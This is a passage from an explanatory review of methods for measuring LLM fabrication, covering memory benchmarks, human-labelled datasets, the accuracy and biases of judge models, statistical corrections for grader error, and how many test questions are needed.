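Chen and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate during extraction and updating and then carry forward into the answers. The clearest support comes from Mem0, whose recall fell from 43% to 3% on the Long set while its correct answers fell from 53% to 28%. Even the 28% overstates how well Mem0 remembered, because a system with no memories could score 24% by answering "unknown" to the 828 questions about absent facts.

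However, when Mem0 lost memories, its omissions doubled and its hallucination rate fell slightly. Memory loss on this scale mostly led to "I don't know" answers.

These comparisons use average scores, so they can't show what caused any particular answer. In *MemGuard*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 wrong answers to LoCoMo questions and traced each one to the earliest step that had failed. For questions that the conversation couldn't answer, 97.7% of the errors began when the system wrote its notes. For questions that it could answer, 63.8% began at retrieval, when the system missed the right note or ranked it too low.

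One of their examples shows how a system can store a false note without outright invention. A user's friend takes ibuprofen for a headache and feels better, and the system stores the general claim that ibuprofen works for headaches. It leaves out a warning that the drug can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. When the user later asks whether to take ibuprofen, the model has a confidently worded but misleading note.

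The 97.7% probably overstates how much of the error comes from the notes alone. If a false note exists, the method attributes the error to the writing stage, even when a more careful model would have ignored the note. GPT-5.2 made the judgments, and the LoCoMo answer key contains errors. Ha and colleagues also have an interest in the result, because their own memory system, MemGuard, sorts facts, events and rules into separate stores. Even so, the result is more direct evidence than HaluMem's averages that a fabricated answer can originate in the notes, long before anyone asks the question.

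The retrieval figure points to a gap in HaluMem, which doesn't score retrieval separately. Chen and colleagues left that score out because retrieval rarely involves a model writing anything new. That is a fair reason in a test of fabrication, but no HaluMem score shows when a poor search caused an answer to fail.

Storing more of the reference memories also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. On the Medium set, MemGuard stored 90.5% of the reference memories and MemOS stored 74.1%, but MemGuard answered 59.5% of the questions correctly, against 67.2% for MemOS. MemGuard used a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, which may explain the difference.

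MemGuard's extraction accuracy was 89.5%, about 28 points above the best earlier system, but GPT-4.1 judged MemGuard and GPT-4o judged the others. With GPT-4o in both roles, on a fifth of the data, MemGuard's accuracy was 74.5% and its lead was about 13 points.

### Separating fabrication from forgetting

Several benchmarks from 2026 try to distinguish a system that invents an answer from one that has lost the fact. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of healthcare assistants, defines its hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers that aren't refusals. It detects refusals by searching for certain phrases, such as ones saying that the information wasn't found.

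This measure separates confident errors from admissions of ignorance, but it is a poor way to rank systems. An assistant that answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and is confidently wrong on the other two has a hallucination rate of 100%. One that answers only 40 correctly, refuses 30 and gives false answers to 30 has a rate of 50%, even though it gives 15 times as many false answers. Dividing the number of false answers by the total number of questions, as HaluMem does, avoids this problem.

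*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, includes a set of 300 questions, about half of which test whether a system uses the wrong person's memories. For example, after storing an essay about Yuki Tanaka, who can't eat shellfish, the system is asked "Does Noah Brooks eat shellfish?" It knows nothing about Brooks and should say so.

To trace lost facts, a judge model checks four things in order:

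1. Is there any trace of the fact in storage?
2. Did the important details survive?
3. Did the search return it?
4. Did the model use it correctly?

The first "no" shows which step failed. Garg and colleagues found that no system was best at everything. StructMem, which stores events and the links between them, did well on chains of cause and effect but badly when it had to keep several compatible preferences, while Mem0 did the opposite. Retrieving more notes or using a stronger model seldom helped much, so they blame the design of the systems more than the intelligence of the models. Their checks start from facts that should be in memory, so the checks are better at finding lost facts than invented ones.

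Outdated facts need a separate score because they are neither forgotten nor invented. *TRACE* (2026) describes a benchmark called Memora that checks each answer for current facts it should contain and old ones it should leave out. An answer that gives both of Maria's employers as current would pass the first check and fail the second.

*Route to Remember* (2026) extends HaluMem by repeating each question 20, 40, 60 and 80 sessions later, which distinguishes facts the system never learned from facts it lost over time. As a comparison, it also puts the reference memory points directly in the prompt. This skips extraction, updating and retrieval, so any remaining errors come from the answering model.

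### The cost of checking every step

Step-by-step scoring finds false notes that no test question covers. HaluMem has more than four memory points for every question, so testing only the answers would miss many false notes. If no question covers Maria's employer, the false note "Park Clinic" doesn't lower the system's score, but it stays in storage and may appear on a form a year later. Checking the notes can also reveal when a correct answer came from a damaged memory.

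The method needs access that many products don't offer. HaluMem requires a way to list the memories from each session. Zep doesn't provide one, so it has no extraction scores. Chen and colleagues had to install Memobase themselves and read its database. MemFail's diagnosis also depends on a function that returns everything in storage. Anyone can run a final-answer test on a closed assistant, though they may have to type the conversations in by hand, as Wu and colleagues did with ChatGPT and Coze.

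Such a test also needs a reference list of what the system should have stored. Designers can write this list for simulated users because they choose the facts. For a real person's conversations, someone would have to decide which details should be stored, and reasonable people would disagree about whether to include a passing remark about parrots, for example. The work of scoring also grows with the number of stored memories. MemOS stored 71,793 on the Medium set, nearly five times the length of the reference list, and the judge had to assess each one.

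*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, suggests a check that doesn't need a complete list. Researchers would remove, corrupt or replace selected memories and see whether the answers change, much as FaithEval does with passages. They would need permission to edit the memory as well as read it, and the test would show only whether the system relies on its memories, not whether the original memories were true.

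## How often the graders are wrong

A published fabrication rate depends on the grader as well as on the model. Researchers measure a grader's errors by having people check the same answers and counting the verdicts that differ. Much of this work uses two collections of human verdicts, RAGTruth and FaithBench.

### How people marked the errors

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 answers from six models. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, summarized news articles and described restaurants and bars from structured data. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or related subjects marked every stretch of text that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. Two people marked each answer independently, and a third reviewed it if their marks differed considerably.

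The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, and 78.8% of the time on which words were wrong. Chance accounts for some of the first figure. About 43% of the answers contained a marked error, so two people marking answers at random at that rate would agree on about 51% of them.

The team also set rules for some cases. A true statement that the source doesn't support counts as an error, though it is flagged separately. If a restaurant's Wi-Fi field is blank, "The restaurant has no Wi-Fi" is also an error, because a blank field doesn't show that there is none. A grader that follows other rules will seem to make mistakes on these cases even if it interprets the text correctly.

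*FaithBench* is smaller and much harder. To build it, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in a study led by Vectara, ran five detectors on summaries from the company's leaderboard. The detectors were Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, two Google classifiers, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. The researchers kept the articles whose summaries the detectors disagreed on most. Each article comes with ten summaries, each from a different model. The first version had 660 summaries, and a later one has 750.

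Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. They sorted the errors they found into three groups:

- *Unwanted* errors contradict the article or add something that is neither in it nor true.
- *Benign* additions aren't in the article, but common knowledge or logic supports them.
- *Questionable* cases are ones that reasonable people might classify differently.

At first the annotators worked alone, and their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. They then discussed the cases, and agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.75 for the clearly faithful and clearly unwanted cases, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category.

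The ranking of models also depends on which categories of error count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of ten when only unwanted errors counted, but joint seventh when benign and questionable ones counted too.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

The usual score for a grader is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of real errors it catches and the share of faithful answers it passes. A coin toss gets 50%. Bao and colleagues tested 12 graders on FaithBench, and the best, GPT-4 Turbo with a simple prompt, got 57.7%.

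These detectors may be much more accurate on ordinary summaries, because FaithBench chose summaries on which detectors disagreed. Suppose two detectors are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 9.5% of summaries, and exactly one of them is right each time. Their average accuracy on the disputed summaries is therefore 50%, as it would be for any other pair, however good. FaithBench used five detectors, so the average need not be exactly 50%, but choosing cases by disagreement still lowers the scores of accurate detectors.

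The selection of cases only partly explains the low scores, because the cases are difficult for other graders too. MiniCheck, a classifier that played no part in the selection, also scored about 55% at best.

A later Vectara paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compares the same graders on FaithBench and three less selective sets. Its figures are balanced accuracies for verdicts on whole summaries, and the FaithBench figures leave out the benign and questionable cases.

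| Grader | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, judge | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini, judge | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, classifier | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, classifier | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |

Some other results are higher, such as those in *RAGBench* (2024), where GPT-4 agreed with people on 93% of the answers in a set meant to resemble real use. But the typical scores in the table imply that a grader gets roughly one verdict in four or five wrong, if its error rate is the same for faithful and unfaithful summaries.

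Graders with similar scores can also make opposite mistakes. In the RAGTruth tests, GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.9% of the answers with marked errors, but 53% of the answers it flagged were faithful. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Niu and colleagues trained on their own data caught 81% of the bad answers, and 23% of the answers it flagged were faithful. A developer who wants to stop every invented detail might prefer GPT-4 Turbo, but the trained model is better for estimating a fabrication rate.

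These graders are all old, and *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores on RAGTruth for newer ones, such as 89.1 for GPT-4.1 against 81.8 for GPT-4o. It also reports that its own 8-billion-parameter detector did better on average than o3 and GPT-5.2 across 12 datasets, at much lower cost. If independent tests confirm this, a benchmark won't need the largest models as graders.

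### Giving the judge marked examples

The Vectara paper's main proposal is FaithJudge, which gives the judge model other models' summaries of the same article, along with the errors people marked in them and their reasons for marking them. For example, if annotators had marked an invented pet deposit in one summary of a lease, the judge would have that example when checking another summary of the same lease.

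FaithBench has ten marked summaries of each article, so the team could grade each summary using the other nine as examples. They used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, first with the prompt from FACTS Grounding and then with the examples.

| Test set | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench | 65.2% | 77.6% |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
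| RAGTruth, descriptions from data | 75.1% | 85.1% |

The FaithBench figures here count benign and questionable cases as errors. On the clear cases alone, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. It missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors (18.7%) and flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones (13.3%). Its rankings of ten models were also closer to the human annotators' than those of Vectara's older leaderboard. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the annotators, and the older leaderboard ordered 16 differently.

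The method works only for documents that already have annotated answers. A company can't use it on a new contract until someone has annotated several answers about that contract. The examples also come from older models, so they may be less useful for catching newer models' mistakes.

Some verdicts are debatable even when the grader has examples. The conference poster for the same paper includes FaithJudge's assessment of a summary of a news story about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. FaithJudge correctly flagged the change from "reportedly carcinogenic" to "carcinogenic". It also flagged the statement that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen", because the plant in the story had only been "slated" for that city. But according to the story, the local government did decide to relocate the factory, and many people would accept the summary's wording.

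### When people checked the labels again

If a judge and a human label disagree, the label may be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary. Two team members then reviewed each case where the two models and the original label didn't all agree.

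| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 235 | 1,600 |
| Disputed | 41 | 242 |
| Reviewed | 41 | 100 |
| Labels changed | 22 | 78 |
| Changed from faithful to hallucinated | 16 | 56 |

The numbers of changed labels are calculated from the study's published percentages. Most of the changes marked errors that the original annotators had apparently missed. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. With the changed labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, although its answers stayed the same.

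The design favoured the models, though. The reviewers saw each model's explanation before deciding, and a confident explanation can persuade someone who would otherwise have passed the summary. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the team took a majority vote that included both models. A fairer test would hide the models' verdicts until the reviewers had given their own. Nobody reviewed the undisputed labels, so the study can't show how often the models and the original annotators agreed on a wrong label.

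Some of the disputes also come from strict rules. The standard version of SummEval counts a summary as faithful only if all three experts rated its consistency five out of five, so a summary with a single four counts as a hallucination.

The results still give a rough limit on what human labels can measure. If all 22 changes in QAGS-C were correct, a perfect grader would have scored only about 91% against the original labels. Two graders that score 90% and 92% on such a set may differ only in how well they match the mistakes in its labels.

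Human verdicts are still the best available standard for long answers, but a single person's verdict is weak. Collecting more votes can improve the labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that annotators of long documents were individually about 77% accurate after two rounds of training, but 89% accurate when two agreed. The team therefore started with two votes per sentence and added more when those conflicted.

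### Biases of judge models

As in FACTS Grounding, the judges in the FaithJudge tests differed widely in strictness. The Vectara team gave three judges marked examples and had them grade the same 511 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash itself flagged 31 answers, o3-mini flagged 52 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71. The measured hallucination rate was 6%, 10% or 14%, depending on the judge.

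This test showed little sign of self-preference, a bias that added about three points to the scores judges gave their own answers in FACTS Grounding. Gemini ranked o3-mini slightly above itself, and o3-mini ranked Gemini above itself. Marked examples may reduce this bias, but three models are too few to be sure.

Roig cites research that documents 12 biases in judge models, including preferences for answers that are longer, appeal to authority or appear in a particular position. Position matters mostly when a judge compares two answers, so it is less of a concern in a test that grades one at a time. The preference for length matters more here, because a longer answer has more room for invented details.

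Judge models can also be too harsh. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, a judge model and people both graded GPT-4o's answers against official ones. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted only 3% of those they rejected, so it put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, compared with 72% when people graded. It often rejected answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific. The test measured correctness rather than faithfulness, but a judge that treats vague answers as false would also inflate a fabrication rate.

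Access to the source also affects how many errors a judge finds. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge found 65% of the marked errors without the source and 91% with it. A fluent invented detail often looks normal until someone compares it with the source. A small language model decided whether each of the judge's complaints matched a marked error, so these percentages include some grading error.

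### How rule-based scoring fails

Rule-based scoring doesn't favor any company's model, but it can misclassify answers. For example, a program that grades the pet-deposit question might accept "N/A" and a short list of equivalents, and count every other answer as fabrication.

| Reply | Problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The lease is silent on pets." | A correct abstention in words that aren't on the list | Fabrication |
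| "Probably N/A, but $300 is typical." | A hedged answer | Depends on whether the program looks for "N/A" or requires an exact match |
| A correct explanation without the required "Final answer:" line | A format failure | Fabrication |
| A long search through the leases that stops at the output limit | A cut-off reply | Fabrication |

Only the hedged reply offers a figure, and it doesn't claim that the figure comes from the lease. Any of these replies could raise RIKER's fabrication rate if the program didn't recognize it as an abstention. Roig publishes the share of cut-off replies separately, so readers can see which models have that problem. The list of accepted equivalents should also catch the most common wordings.

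There appears to be no published measurement of how often RIKER's program misjudges a reply. Such errors matter most for the models that fabricate least. If the program wrongly rejected 1% of correct abstentions, most of GLM 4.5's fabrication rate of 1.19% would be scoring error. The same mistake would hardly affect the score of a model that fabricates 50% of the time. Someone could settle this by reading a few hundred rejected replies.

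Measurements from other benchmarks suggest that finding the answer in a reply is usually harder than comparing it with the key. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, compared grading by fixed rules with grading by GPT-5 on 95,072 replies to questions with whole-number answers. The rules could extract a final answer from only 74.1% of the replies, but when they did, they agreed with GPT-5 99.3% of the time. A benchmark that used these rules and counted every unreadable reply as wrong would have failed about a quarter of all replies, including any that were correct.

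Names and phrases are harder to grade than numbers. In *Inside-Out* (2025), exact match accepted 669 answers to one type of question, and a judge accepted another 2,887 that were worded differently. Human checks suggested that the judge was nearly always right when it accepted an answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that an answer key containing "Federal Bureau of Investigation" should also accept "the FBI" and "F.B.I.".

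The answer key can be incomplete. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) reports that during development many models kept giving the same "wrong" answers, which turned out to be valid synonyms missing from the key.

A simple rule can still be more accurate than a judge model. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. On Yelp listings, the fabrication rate from a word-matching rule was 5 percentage points off the human one, and the rate from a judge model was 7.5 points off. But that was the judge's worst result on any catalogue, and the five alternatives were off by 28 to 53 points at their worst. The people who labelled the items could see the judge's verdict, which probably made the judge look more accurate than it was.

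### The same score every time can still be wrong

Rule-based scoring makes results easy to reproduce, but it repeats the same mistakes in every run. If a program wrongly rejects "The lease is silent on pets" once, it will reject it in all eight runs, and the eight fabrication rates will be close to each other but too high.

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) found the same difference between repeatability and validity in judge models. They had GPT-4o score replies to open-ended tasks five times using a scoring guide and a reference answer, then removed both aids.

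| | With guide and model answer | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between GPT-4o's own scores (1 = perfect) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.67 | 0.49 |

GPT-4o's repeated scores remained almost as consistent with each other, but they matched people's scores much less well. A benchmark that reported only the consistency of repeated scores would not have shown this drop.

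Making a judge perfectly repeatable can make it slightly less accurate. When the researchers set the judge to choose the most probable token each time, it gave identical scores on every attempt. Those scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human scores, compared with 0.67 for the average of five varied scores. The difference is small and the tasks didn't test faithfulness, but Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

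### Recovering the true rate

If researchers know how often a grader errs, they can correct the published rate. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and fabricates in 3% of them, and the grader misses 20% of the fabrications and flags 5% of the faithful answers. The grader then flags 240 fabrications and 485 faithful answers, which gives a published rate of 7.25%. Researchers who know both error rates can use them to recover the true rate of 3%.

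| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 300 | 240 |
| Faithful | 9,700 | 485 |
| Total | 10,000 | 725 |

The published rate would be 7.25%, more than double the true one, and two thirds of the flagged answers would be faithful. As a formula, with *p* for the true rate:

observed rate = *p* × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

= 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0725

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

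*p* = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.0725 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.0225 ÷ 0.75 = 0.03

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models. The paper's formula uses sensitivity and specificity, each of which is 1 minus one of the two error rates.

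The formula also shows that grading errors make models look more alike. A second model that fabricates in 6% of its answers, twice as many as the first, would have an observed rate of 9.5%, only about a third higher than the first model's 7.25%. The ranking is still correct, but only because the grader has the same error rates on both models. If the first model's writing style raised the grader's false-alarm rate on its answers to 8%, its observed rate would be 10.2%, and it would look worse than the second model.

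Researchers estimate a grader's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled. When fabrication is rare, the estimate of the false-alarm rate matters most. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate changes the corrected fabrication rate by about 1.3 points, while the same error in the miss rate changes it by 0.04 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how uncertainty in the error rates affects the final estimate.

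If people label 100 answers as faithful and the grader flags five of them, the true false-alarm rate could be between about 2% and 11%. A false-alarm rate of 2% would give a corrected fabrication rate of 6.7%, while any rate above 7.25% would give a negative one, which is impossible. With 1,000 faithful answers and 50 flags, the false-alarm rate would be between about 3.8% and 6.5%, and the corrected fabrication rate between about 1% and 4.5%. That range is still wide, and it leaves out the uncertainty in the other two numbers.

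The study of recommenders had only three labelled examples of invented items for one film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

An interval for a corrected rate should include uncertainty about the grader's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this. A judge model decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and the researchers had human labels for 164 pairs. They resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time varying the judge's error rates within the range the labels allowed and applying the correction. The spread of the results gave the interval. They had to assume that the judge was wrong equally often on pairs of human comments, which the labeled pairs didn't include.

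A judge's error rates on hard cases can't be used to correct its scores on ordinary ones. FaithJudge, for example, had a false-alarm rate of 13.3% on FaithBench's clear cases, but its leaderboard gives an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro a hallucination rate of 7.6%. Correcting that figure with the FaithBench error rates would give about −8%, so the judge must raise fewer false alarms on the leaderboard's mix of tasks, most of which come from RAGTruth.

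The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces this to the denominator, which is small for a weak grader. The denominator equals twice the grader's balanced accuracy minus one, so it is 0.68 for FaithJudge on the clear cases and about 0.15 for the best detector in the original FaithBench tests. Dividing by 0.15 makes any error in the numerator more than six times as large.

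The paper also considers a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ controls how much the judge's verdicts count. Suppose people find fabrication in 3% of a sample, while the judge flags 8% of the sample and 7.25% of all the answers. With λ set to 1, the corrected rate is 3% + (7.25% − 8%) = 2.25%. This method avoids dividing by a small number, but it needs human labels for every model tested. The 1978 correction can reuse one calibration set for many models, as long as the judge errs equally often on all of them.

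### Choosing and combining graders

| | Rule-based scoring | Judge model | Entailment classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same score every time | Can vary between attempts and when the developer updates the model | Same score in principle, but changes with a new version |
| Validity | Very good once it finds a number; worse for names, phrases and unexpected wording | About 70–80% balanced accuracy for older models on ordinary summaries, and better with marked examples | About 65–80% on the same sets, and close to chance on FaithBench |
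| Cost | Almost nothing per answer, but someone must build the key | Highest, with one or more model calls per answer | Low, since some have only about 100 million parameters |
| Answer types | Numbers, names, lists, labels and fixed abstentions | Almost any, including summaries and explanations | Claims or summaries with a source to compare |
| Known biases | Penalizes unusual wording, format failures and cut-off replies | Differences in strictness, and preferences for its own answers or longer ones | Uneven results across tasks, and trouble with subtle errors |

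A sensible way to grade short answers is to apply rules first and use a judge for replies the rules can't parse. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* does this for multiple-choice questions and records which method graded each reply. It excludes replies the judge can't interpret instead of counting them as wrong. A benchmark that excludes replies should publish how many, because otherwise a model could improve its score by failing to finish the hard questions. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) also uses a judge when its rules find no match, and people agreed with more than 95% of the 100 judge verdicts they checked.

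RIKER could adopt the same approach with little extra work, because a judge would need to check only the rejected replies to absent-fact questions. There would be few of these for the models with the lowest fabrication rates, where scoring errors matter most.

Long answers have no answer key, so classifiers, language-model judges or people must grade them. A panel of judges from different companies can sometimes help, but voting can't remove a mistake that most of the panel makes. In the FaithJudge tests, a majority vote of three judges beat o3-mini alone on three of the four sets, by at most 3.1 points, and did worse on the fourth.

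People should therefore check a random sample of the verdicts, including answers the graders passed. If they reviewed only the 725 flagged answers in the example above, they would clear the 485 false alarms but miss the 60 fabrications among the 9,275 passed answers, so their reported rate of 2.4% would be too low. Even sampling would find few of the missed fabrications, since 300 randomly chosen passed answers would contain only about two.

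## How many test items are needed

Even with a perfect grader, a fabrication rate can be misleading if it comes from too few questions. In the 32K test of his first study, Roig ran every model eight times on 110 questions, about 11 of which concerned absent facts. GLM 4.5 never fabricated, which the paper calls "perfect hallucination resistance", while Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated in 40.9% of its answers. In the March 2026 study, Roig used far more questions, and the best-case rates were 1.19% for GLM 4.5 and 7.04% for Qwen3 Next 80B.

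The March paper doesn't give the number of absent-fact questions, but nearly all of its best-case rates at 32K are multiples of 1/1,008, which fits 126 questions asked eight times each.

Roig had already noticed that Qwen3 Next's rate was much lower on longer prompts in the first study (9.6% at 128K and 15.2% at 200K). He attributed the 32K result to "a test measurement limitation", because that test had only 11 absent-fact questions, so each one accounted for about nine percentage points. Between the studies, Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 62.5% to 40.0%, while Qwen3 Coder 480B's rose from 6.8% to 12.2%.

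The number of questions wasn't the only difference. The first study used a single temperature, 0.4, while the March figures are the lowest rates across four temperatures and up to three kinds of hardware. Whether using 11 questions could explain the change in Qwen3 Next's rate depends partly on how much a rate from 11 questions can vary by chance.

### An interval for a measured rate

The usual 95% interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* independent questions is:

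*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For 5 fabrications in 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 9.3%. Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, recommends this kind of interval for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The paper treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the researchers could have asked, so the interval describes the rate on that larger set, which is what a buyer wants to know.

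The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation is too poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

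The simulated scores covered the whole range from 0% to 100%, and the formula does worse near the ends, where fabrication rates tend to be. If a model's true rate is 5% and the test has 100 questions, the interval contains the true rate only about 88% of the time. If the model doesn't fabricate at all on the test, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model never fabricates.

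Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The Wilson interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 5 fabrications in 100 answers, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. If the true rate is 5%, an interval calculated this way from 100 answers contains it about 97% of the time. Standard statistical software includes the Wilson interval, so there is little reason to use the simpler Wald formula for a small test. With thousands of questions, the two give almost the same result.

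The Wilson interval for Qwen3 Next's 40.9% on 11 questions runs from about 18% to 68%, which is very wide but still excludes 7%. If the true rate were 7%, a model would fabricate on at least four of 11 questions in only about one test in 190. Such a result is somewhat less surprising given that Roig tested 33 models and this one drew attention because it was unusual. Even so, the small number of questions probably isn't the whole explanation. It would be a good explanation if the true rate were about 20%, which is almost exactly what another test in the first study found.

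### What zero fabrications can prove

GLM 4.5's score of zero needs a different calculation. If a model's true fabrication rate is *p*, the chance that it answers *n* independent questions without fabricating is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 11 questions, the bound is about 24%. A model that invents an answer to almost a quarter of absent-fact questions would get a perfect score on one in 20 such tests. If the 88 answers from all eight runs were independent, the bound would be about 3.3%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of questions, gives 3.4% for 88 but is less accurate for very small tests.

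The March result doesn't contradict the earlier result of zero fabrications, because a model with a true fabrication rate of 2% would get a perfect score on 11 questions about 80% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent questions without a single fabrication, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

### Repeated runs are not new questions

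The 88 answers aren't independent, because they are eight attempts at each of 11 questions. If a model invents a pet deposit for one lease in the first run, it will probably do so again in the second, so the second run adds little evidence about what the model would do with another lease.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which also arises when they interview several people in one household. The *design effect* measures how much grouping increases the variance of a result:

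design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same question. Answers to the same question vary as much as answers to different questions when ρ is 0, and are all the same when ρ is 1. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision.

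With eight runs and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.6, so 88 answers carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The value 0.8 is an assumption, because there appears to be no published measurement of ρ for repeated runs of a fabrication test. The table shows how much the result depends on ρ.

| ρ | Independent answers that 88 are worth | Approximate upper bound after zero fabrications |
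|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 3% |
| 0.33 | 26 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 13 | 20% |
| 1 | 11 | 24% |

The 0.33 comes from an example in which Miller assumes that the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. More runs cannot raise the effective number of questions above the actual number divided by ρ. At ρ = 0.8, 11 questions would be worth fewer than 14 independent questions, no matter how many times they were run.

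Miller therefore advises researchers to average the scores for each question and then calculate the uncertainty from how those averages vary between questions, rather than pooling all the answers as if each came from a different question.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model invents a deposit in 60% of its attempts at one question. At temperature zero, it might always invent one. All eight runs would then agree, so ρ would be 1 and seven of them would be redundant. Miller warns that changing the temperature can also change the average score, so researchers shouldn't do it just to reduce noise.

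### Planning a test

The interval formula also works in reverse. To measure a fabrication rate of about 5% to within two percentage points either way, a researcher needs:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 460 questions

Halving the margin to one point would take four times as many. The 126 absent-fact questions in the March study fall well short of 460, even with eight runs. At ρ = 0.8, their 1,008 answers are worth about 153 independent ones. GLM 4.5's rate of 1.19% therefore has an interval of roughly 0.3% to 4.5%, and Qwen3 Next's rate of 7.04% has an interval of about 4% to 12%. The study gives good evidence that GLM 4.5 fabricates less than Qwen3 Next, but it can't rank the five models with rates between 5.06% and 7.04%.

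Comparing two models takes many more questions, because both rates are uncertain. The researcher also has to decide how often the test should detect a real difference, which is its *power*. A common choice is 80% power, with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For true rates of 5% and 7%, and different questions for each model:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200 questions per model

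A test with 126 questions per model would usually miss this difference, even though the second model fabricates 40% more often. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that the models fabricate equally often.

Writing this many questions by hand is expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a collection of 510 contracts, labelled by law students and checked by lawyers, that cost an estimated $2 million. RIKER mainly requires computing time. Asking 1,008 different questions once each would take about as much computing as asking 126 questions eight times each. At a measured rate of 5%, the interval would shrink from about 2.5–9.7% to 3.8–6.5%, as long as the new questions were independent of each other.

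### Giving both models the same questions

Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Some questions about absent facts are likely to make nearly every model fabricate an answer, perhaps because another lease contains a similar clause. A test that happens to include many of these questions will raise both models' fabrication rates, but the difference between the rates will change much less.

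Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question and then finding the uncertainty of the average difference. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the two models' scores. With a correlation of 0.5, which Miller uses in an example, the test of 5% against 7% needs about 1,120 questions instead of 2,200. The expected results would look like this:

| | Model B fabricates | Model B doesn't |
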